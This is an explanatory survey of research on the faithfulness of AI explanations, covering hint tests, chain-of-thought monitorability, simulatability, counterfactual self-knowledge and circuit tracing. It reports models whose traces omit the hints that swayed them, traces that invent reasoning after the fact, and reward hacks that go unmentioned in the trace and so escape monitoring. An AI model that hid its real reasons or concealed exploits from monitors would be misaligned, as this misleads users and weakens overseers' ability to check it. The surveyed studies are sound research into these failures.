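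*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of planting hints to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct option. These features changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the reasoning traces did not mention them.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the trace affects the answer. They truncated traces written by Claude models, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, and checked whether the answer changed.

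Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 8 = 400" and answers 400. A researcher changes 408 to 418, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model now answers 410, it used the written number. If it still answers 400, it may never have needed the trace, or it may have recalculated the product and corrected the mistake. The edited trace is also off-distribution, since the model would be unlikely to write 418 by itself.

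Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the trace on the answer varied a lot from task to task. It can also vary within one trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which the text had less and less influence on the answer from about 70% to 85% of the way through.

A trace can pass this test and still fail the hint test. If the professor's remark leads the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B, editing the argument may well change the answer. The trace was a real cause of the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that the professor's remark prompted the argument.

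### How often traces mention the hint

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Ordinary language models probably do worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often, even after accounting for false positives.

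Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions from two standard benchmarks. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options. Young scored each trace in two ways. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, Young searched the trace for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. If there was no match, three other language models decided by majority vote whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

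| What the hint claimed | Cases where the answer moved | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrases then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
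| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The largest gap in the table is for the expert's opinion, and the scoring rules may explain it. A trace might begin "The professor believes it's B, but let me work this out" and then argue its way to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor. A judge looking for dependence could easily decide that the trace presents the professor's view as irrelevant. The phrase search therefore measures whether a trace names the hint, while the judge assesses whether it admits relying on the hint. Shanklin and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between measures of attribution, which also came from differences over what "faithful" should mean. There are also ordinary measurement problems. For instance, the panel saw at most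 4,000 characters of each trace, and the longest traces were several times that length. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) proposes a framework for testing how reliable the measures of trace faithfulness are.

Young concludes that readers should be cautious about the absolute rates but that the ranking of models is stable across the two methods. The published figures don't really support the claim about ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with the single judge and first with the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. The bottom of the ranking is steadier, and Seed-1.6-Flash comes last with both methods, at 39.7% and 37.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale got the highest score from the single judge, 89.9%. Size explained very little of the difference between models. In the two families where Young compared an older model with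 a newer one, the newer one did better.

Hints of the same general type can also produce different results across studies. Young cites Cornish and Rogers (2025), who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it reported 94.6% of harmful hints but less than 2% of helpful ones.

### The trace and the answer people see

Many products show users the final answer and hide or shorten the trace, so Young searched traces and answers separately for words connected with the hint. About 87.5% of the traces contained such a word, but only 28.6% of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers.

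Young's second paper sorts a slightly different selection of cases from the same experiment, so it adds detail but is not an independent confirmation:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Word searches are a crude measure because the lists included words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint and are more likely to appear in longer texts. The true gap could be smaller than 59 percentage points, though coincidental matches are very unlikely to explain a result of 93% against zero.

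In the first paper, Young describes the models as suppressing their acknowledgement of the hint. But an answer of two or three sentences leaves out most of a trace of several thousand words, and the counts don't distinguish concealment from brevity. One could check by counting how often the answers include other decisive steps from the traces. Young's second paper proposes a less sinister explanation, that training which rewards only correct answers may teach models to drop such remarks from the visible text. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

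### Ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might handle them differently from anything in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything. They asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the order reversed. If the correct answer to "Is X bigger than Y?" is no, the correct answer to "Is Y bigger than X?" is yes.

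One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs. One trace correctly gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. One of those traces gave the reason that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that something other than geography was biasing the model towards no.

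Arcuschin and colleagues ran 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

- Accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on questions of that type.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against the lean.

The rates of unfaithful pairs were much lower than the hint tests might suggest. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude's rate understates its unfaithfulness a little, because it declined at least once to answer 27% of the questions. With a much longer allowance, it declined on 6.5%, and its rate rose slightly. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions remained ambiguous after filtering,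 which could matter for models whose rates are below 1%.

These percentages are not comparable with those from the hint test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% is a share of the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Its 0.04% is a share of all the pairs, including the great majority in which no hidden influence was strong enough to show up. The second figure can therefore be low even if the model seldom mentions the influences that do sway it.

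Some of the unfaithful pairs may contain faithful traces, because rewording a question may change which facts a model retrieves and reasons from. In a typical model, about half the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited. But in about 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which retrieval can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean in the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

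### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

A trace that omits the professor may still be accurate in everything it includes. Young cites Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves things out. The lender's letter that gives high debt as the reason doesn't mention the scoring system's programming language, but that omission doesn't make the letter unfaithful.

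This reply is right about the word "faithful", because a trace can be unfaithful in at least two ways. It can omit a cause, or it can state a cause that had no effect. The hint test detects omissions. If the model wrote three paragraphs of biology and those paragraphs led it to B, the biology was part of the cause, and the test has not shown that the model made up its reasoning.

But the omitted cause in a hint test is important. The researchers kept the case because the answer would have been different without the hint, and a user who could learn only one fact about the decision would probably want to know about the hint. Le Merrer and Trédan's dishonest lender misled the 65-year-old in much the same way, by citing her debt and leaving out her age.

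Some traces come much closer to invention. In many of Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs, the model changed its facts to suit the answer, for example by citing two different release dates for the same film. They found another kind of invention when they gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and examined only the correct answers. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, found that it failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though the trace contains no such examination. The answer, n = 1, is correct, so the model must have guessed it, remembered it or worked it out in some way that the trace doesn't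 show.

When the researchers showed the strongest models these steps in a separate conversation, the models classified them as illogical, so lack of ability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. All three reasoning models they tested had fewer such shortcuts than the same developers' ordinary models.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

To use the professor's hint, the model only has to copy a letter, so the trace doesn't have to mention the hint. Other influences take many steps to act on, and the more the answer depends on written steps, the less of the work the trace can leave out. For example, a model that can't multiply two eight-digit numbers internally has to write down partial products and read them back, so anyone who reads the trace can see them.

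This is the main reason some researchers think the hint tests give too gloomy a picture. Young reports that Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour may not need the trace to reveal every influence on every answer, as long as it reveals any long and harmful piece of work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, as one would expect if the extra text contains work the model needed to do.

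*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces for legibility, meaning that a person can follow them, and for coverage, meaning that they contain all the reasoning the answer needed. It uses hard problems that the model solves, since easy ones may not require any written reasoning. It distinguishes coverage from faithfulness. A trace could contain a complete and readable argument for the answer even though the model reached the answer some other way.

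Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, and models are getting better at working without it. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two proxies for how well people can monitor traces: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control what its trace contains. The ability to work without written reasoning rose as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and some changes of architecture raised it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

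draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the first trend. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better, and the post finds that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. Since lowering perplexity is one of the main ways developers improve their models, this is an awkward correlation. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models point the same way, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

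A finding that models can't solve a certain kind of problem without a trace therefore applies only to the models tested. It has to be checked again for each successor.

### Why one trace cannot certify itself

Two models could receive the same question with the professor's remark attached, write identical traces, and both answer B. Without the remark, the first model would have answered C, while the second would still have answered B. The trace therefore leaves out the decisive cause of the first model's answer but nothing important about the second's. Since the texts are identical, no reader can tell from the text which model wrote it. Adding "I reached this answer independently of the professor" wouldn't help, because both models could write that too.

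The argument has the same form as the bouncer problem. It applies to omissions and to reasons that merely sound right, but not to every fault, because some traces contain errors that a reader can spot. A mathematician who reads the Putnam trace, for example, can see that one failed example proves nothing about all larger n. Such a flaw is a reason to distrust the answer, but the absence of visible flaws shows only that the trace is plausible. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly recommend using traces to discount unreliable outputs, not to certify good ones.

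Any justification for trusting a trace that looks fine must therefore come from outside the trace. In practice it comes from disclosure rates that researchers have measured over many other prompts, combined with a guess about how common hidden influences are. Suppose a hint decides 300 answers out of 1,000, and the traces disclose it in 70% of those cases. That leaves 90 answers that depend on an undisclosed hint. If none of the other 700 traces mentions a hint, then 790 traces don't mention one, and 90 of them, or 11%, omit a hint that decided the answer. With a disclosure rate of 83%, the figure is 51 out of 751, or 7%. If a hint decides only 10 answers in 1,000, the figure is 3 out of 993, or 0.3%, even with a disclosure rate of 70%.

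The reader's trace is the same in all three calculations. They differ in the information they use about other cases, including the choice between two scoring methods that gave roughly 70% and 83% for the same set of traces.

A rate like that records how the model's explanations behave over many cases. Measuring it requires neither the model's weights nor any understanding of how the model works. Young obtained all the responses through a commercial service that returned only text. Trust in a single trace therefore does depend on knowing something about the model in general, but that knowledge can be much less than an account of the model that a person could understand.

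The record also tells most people less than they want to know, because it concerns the average case. An applicant who learns that 93% of such traces hide nothing still doesn't know whether hers does. If she suspects that something in the prompt influenced the decision, a counterfactual check can give her a more direct answer. Someone removes the suspected influence from the prompt and runs the model again, several times if the answers vary.

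### Whether the rates carry over

A record of past cases is useful only if new cases resemble them. Even within Young's experiment, the average acknowledgment rate is a poor predictor of the rate for a particular hint. Qwen3.5-27B's traces acknowledged the hint about the grader 96.4% of the time and the expert's opinion 24.2% of the time, according to the same judge. Young had expected subtle hints to produce the lowest rates, but the low rates came from social pressure (an expert's view, the model's own earlier answer) and the high ones mostly from hints that involved breaking rules. If researchers can't predict the rate for the next kind of hint in the same experiment, they have little basis for predicting it for influences nobody has tested.

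The rate can also change a lot when the experiment changes only slightly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons: the later study's hints were more explicit, the service may have been running an updated version of the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which are not much like loan files or medical histories.

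Traces may also become less informative in newer models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that traces may be informative only because of how developers currently train frontier models. Even rewards that depend only on the final answer can affect the trace, since the same weights often produce both. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that its traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

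Rates can change within a single training run too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where the rewards depended partly on the trace. During the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (cases where it exploited the scoring instead of doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the rewards no longer depended on the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Training can also improve monitoring. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, which helped in three models whose traces had become less useful.

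So a faithfulness rate applies only to one version of a model and one kind of prompt, and it has to be measured repeatedly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes indicators for this purpose. It divides the monitoring of traces into five successive conditions and measures each separately, so that when several fail together, the earliest shows where the problem began. Regular reports of these indicators would reveal a decline between versions, but not how a model treats a kind of prompt that none of the measurements include.

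A general property of the model would carry over to new prompts better than a rate does. If a model cannot do more than a certain amount of reasoning without writing it down, that limit applies to every prompt. But tests can only support such a limit, not prove it, as with a Lipschitz constant.

Even a proven limit would cover only influences that take a lot of computation to act on. Many of the influences that matter most to a refused applicant are simple. For example, her age is a single entry in her file, and a model can count it against her without writing out any steps.

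## Whether explanations help predict the next decision

A hint test works only on a model that follows the hint, and the strongest models do so less and less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a test that needs no hint. If an explanation gives a model's real reasons for a decision, reading it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property simulatability. A refused loan applicant relies on it when she reads that her debt was too high and concludes that the lender would approve her if she owed less.

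### Predicting with and without the explanation

The test goes like this:

1. Give a language model a case, such as the description of a patient, and collect its answer and its explanation.
2. Take a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. Show an observer the first case, the model's answer to it and the second case, and ask what the model will answer this time.
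4. Ask again, with the explanation included.
5. Run the model on the second case and score both predictions.

An observer gets many predictions right without any explanation, so only the improvement counts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that was possible, and call the result the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

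If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 78%, they remove 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of about 0.27. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative number means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six are tables that they turned into short descriptions, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who might resign. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models acted as observers. The explanations helped for all 18 models, and these five give the range:

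| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |

A small model had the highest score. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models did better, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. For the Qwen models, short explanations written for the user helped observers more than the full reasoning traces, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long and nobody had asked the model to pick out the important features in them.

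The score also depends on who is predicting. The three weaker observers improved by 11 or 12 percentage points and closed about a third of their gap, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points and closed a little under a quarter of theirs. Part of the benefit came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer had stayed the same, the weaker observers wrongly predicted a change 30% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 15% to 20% with it. A better observer makes fewer of these errors to begin with, so I would not treat 35% as a fixed property of GPT-5.2's explanations.

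The gain depends even more on the subject of the decisions. Averaged over all the models, it was 43% on the diabetes data and 6% on the driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so an observer would have predicted its decisions better by ignoring its explanations.

### Explanations that misled every observer

All five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is a little strong, since the definition does not require that any observer would have been right without the explanation.

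Some of the cases still deserve the label. In one dilemma, a car with no brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. Claude Opus 4.5 appealed to "the principle of not taking active measures" to harm others, and GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving. The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Under a rule against acting, the car would still hit the barrier, but both models chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

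Each model answered each version once, so either reversal could be a fluke. But inconsistent answers don't explain most of the failures. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that an observer who always knew its most likely answer would close 78% of the gap, while its explanations closed only 36%.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted an income above $50,000 for a white executive who had never married. Its explanation cited her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but didn't mention race or marital status. The model predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced executive whose description was otherwise the same. Because race and marital status both differed, the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

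The income data as a whole don't support the idea that models hide their use of sensitive features. Misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not race, sex or age changed, but were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasons into words.

### Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could

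To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the same case.

| Model family | Gap closed by the model's own explanations | Gap closed by other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
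| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One pair of cases shows how the difference can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's emphasized that her salary was low for her age and education. In the second case, she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted both models' answers to the second case when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

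Mayne, Kang and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about its own decisions that an outsider cannot get from the model's inputs and outputs. The advantage held in every model family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. This includes Gemma 3, whose models write no reasoning trace they could consult.

I find the advantage convincing but the interpretation less so. Other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the observers was not private to the model. Those other models were explaining their own answers, which happened to be the same, rather than trying to explain the model in question. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's past decisions might well have given more helpful explanations than GPT-5.2 did. A model could also have the advantage without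 examining itself. If it learned from its training data that new employees often resign, it will tend to give that fact weight when it answers and to mention it when it explains.

### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

A more demanding test of self-knowledge is to ask a model for a counterfactual, a change to the input that would reverse its decision, and then run the model on the changed input. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave this test to seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They built three datasets on income, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features. They collected each model's answer for every possible combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse any answer.

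When asked simply for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked but was far bigger than necessary. All of o3's suggestions worked. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house the dataset allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That counterfactual is true, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about the point at which o3's answer changes.

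When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most suggestions failed. On the income data, the average success rate across models fell from 97% to 36%. o3 succeeded about 40% of the time. No model found the smallest working change in more than 32% of cases in any dataset. A refused applicant who followed such advice would often be refused again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures, and the most likely one is that the models fail to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its answer to the changed case. It wrote about the decision as if some other system had made it. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers don't explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91.4% of its failed suggestions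 on the income data also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since o3 was perfect at judging which of four cases was closest to a given one.

This is perhaps unsurprising, since ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. It is also consistent with the small advantage in the later study. A model can correctly report that length of service affects its decision but fail to predict how many years would be enough. These models are well behind today's, and newer ones may do better, but there is little reason to rely on that when someone can test the suggested change by running the model on it.

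### When the observers are people

The observers so far were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both models and people, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Explanations raised a stronger language-model judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 31.

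Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth report in their abstract that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both judges and humans, but the humans' improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

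The volunteers' notes suggest why. An explanation helped when it contained a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

The human result may not apply to the medical and employment cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and predicting its answer to a new factual question depends partly on knowing which claims it treats as true, a problem that Mayne, Kang and colleagues chose their pairs of cases to avoid. But on the two-answer questions that the volunteers answered, the language-model judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time. So a gain measured with language models is weak evidence that a loan officer would benefit too.

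### Generalising from a few explanations

People who read several explanations also start to form a picture of the whole model. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether that picture is accurate. They suspected what psychologists call an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people tend to believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it or use what they know.

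Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of the risk of default for each. Colours showed the SHAP value of every entry. Participants could load more requests and try out invented ones. They then took an eight-question test. In six questions they placed a new applicant's predicted risk in one of five bands, and in two they chose which of three applicants the model would rate highest or lowest. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The 40 people supervised by a moderator averaged 2.85, and the 107 people working alone online averaged 2.66.

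The online group had rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing the predictions alone, and at 4.75 after exploring the SHAP values. The rating barely changed after they took the test, but once they saw their results it fell to 3.64, below where it had started. The experiment shows that people felt they understood a good deal more than they could use on the test. It can't show how much the SHAP values helped, because Chromik and colleagues did not give the test to anyone who had seen no explanations. Common sense about loans might account for the extra correct answers.

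The explanations themselves might be at fault, since SHAP leaves out how features interact. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) ruled out that problem by using models simple enough to read, a small decision tree and a logistic regression, with explanations that were perfectly faithful to them. The models predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Each of 200 people saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other.

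For example, a bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall, and people judged the statement that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed the size of each feature's importance but not the direction of its effect. People understood this kind of chart well, along with plots of how the prediction changes as two features vary, but they also over-interpreted these explanations most often. They found counterfactuals harder to understand but over-interpreted them less. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing.

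According to *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025), stating an explanation's scope helps prevent readers from over-generalising, but it may not be enough, because nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out and readers still have to understand the list.

### Turning explanations into rules and counting the exceptions

Developers also want a general picture of how a model behaves. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) notes that common tools, including the SHAP software, produce one by averaging the absolute size of each feature's attributions over the training data, although methods for explaining single decisions were not designed for this. The average hides both the direction of each effect and how much it varies from case to case.

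Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, proposed writing down the generalisation as a rule and testing it on many explanations. Their first example is a film review in which a classifier correctly detected a positive opinion. SHAP gave the word "memorable" a value of 0.48. A reader might conclude that the model gives strongly positive words strongly positive weight. As a rule, this becomes "any word at least as positive as 'memorable' has a SHAP value between 0.48 and 1". Three numbers then describe its quality:

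- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to, here 1.6%.
- Validity is how often the rule is right about those words, here 3.1%.
- Sharpness is the chance that a word's value picked at random would fall outside the predicted range, here 99.8%.

The natural conclusion from that one explanation is therefore wrong about 97% of the time. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4% but lowers sharpness to 28.6%, because most words of any kind have values in that range.

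Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah wrote nine rules that together covered every word, in about three hours and with software to tune the ranges. On reviews they had not used for tuning, the rules were right 89.4% of the time with a sharpness of 26.2%. Ranges that wide would be right about 74% of the time for words picked at random, so the rules gained about 15 percentage points. The researchers call the resulting understanding crude. Eleven rules for a second model, which detects whether two questions mean the same thing, did about equally well.

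Words such as "the" and "of" should hardly matter to a film review's verdict, but in this exercise more than a third of them had SHAP values outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, mostly positive. The researchers attribute this to SHAP's method of hiding words to measure their effect, which leaves ungrammatical text that the model rates more negatively. This is a real fact about the model that a casual reader would miss, but it concerns sentences the model would seldom be given in use.

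These rules summarise SHAP values, so if SHAP misdescribes the model, even a rule with perfect validity will misdescribe it in the same way. A prediction test avoids this weakness because it compares the reader's conclusions with what the model does.

### What a good prediction score leaves open

Like hint tests, prediction tests need only the ability to run the model. They test only whether an explanation holds for similar cases. For Qwen3-32B, the gain shrank steadily as the researchers let the second case differ in up to three and then up to five features. A gain measured on patients who differ in two respects may well not hold for patients who differ in six.

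An explanation can also score well while describing the process wrongly. "It checked the income first" predicts the lender's decisions just as well if the lender's program only looks up the answer in a table. Testing only on real cases can also hide errors about which information the model uses. Mayne, Kang and colleagues took their pairs from real data because invented ones can be absurd, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. But suppose the lender records the same income from a form and a payslip, and its model uses only the payslip. An explanation that names the form will predict every real case correctly. Only an invented applicant whose two figures differ could reveal the error.

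Readers can't tell from an average gain which explanations to trust. A rise from 70 to 78 correct predictions in 100 could mean that the explanations corrected eight wrong predictions and spoiled no right ones, or that they corrected 20 and spoiled 12. The model's stated confidence helps a little. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised observers' accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 when it reported medium confidence. The pattern was the same for the other proprietary models but inconsistent for the smaller open ones.

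One can test a single explanation directly by using it to predict what the model will do in ten or twenty cases close to the one it explains, and then running the model on those cases. A bank could do this for every letter it sends, though the applicant could not.

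## Tracing one output through a model's internals

Prediction tests compare only answers, so researchers have to examine the calculation inside a model to find out how it reached an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to do this for one output of a language model by drawing an attribution graph. The core calculation follows *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024.

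### Building a graph for one prompt

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between token positions, and MLP layers process the information at each position. Every layer adds its result to a running total for that position, and later layers read from the total. Neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things.

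The method works around this in six steps:

1. Train a more readable substitute for the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reads the same running totals and learns to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs. It does this with "features", units that stay inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features were active at each token.
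2. Run the original model on one prompt and freeze what the substitute does not explain. The researchers record where attention went and hold it constant. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. Calculate how much each active feature influences each later feature and the output.
4. Prune the graph. Dropping the least influential features typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
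5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles.
6. Change features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Freezing reduces the third step to multiplication and addition. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection for this prompt. Suppose a source with an activation of 2 has a weight of 0.6 to some target. It contributes 1.2. If two other sources contribute 0.3 and −0.5, the target's total input is 1.0, and the target becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

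With the error nodes included, the frozen version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the graph is right, because a substitute that had learned nothing would match just as well, with the error nodes making up the entire difference. Evidence for the graph has to come from the last step.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's answer to "36+59=" and found several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers of roughly the right size leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so these two paths are enough to determine the answer. A third path of intermediate precision also contributes.

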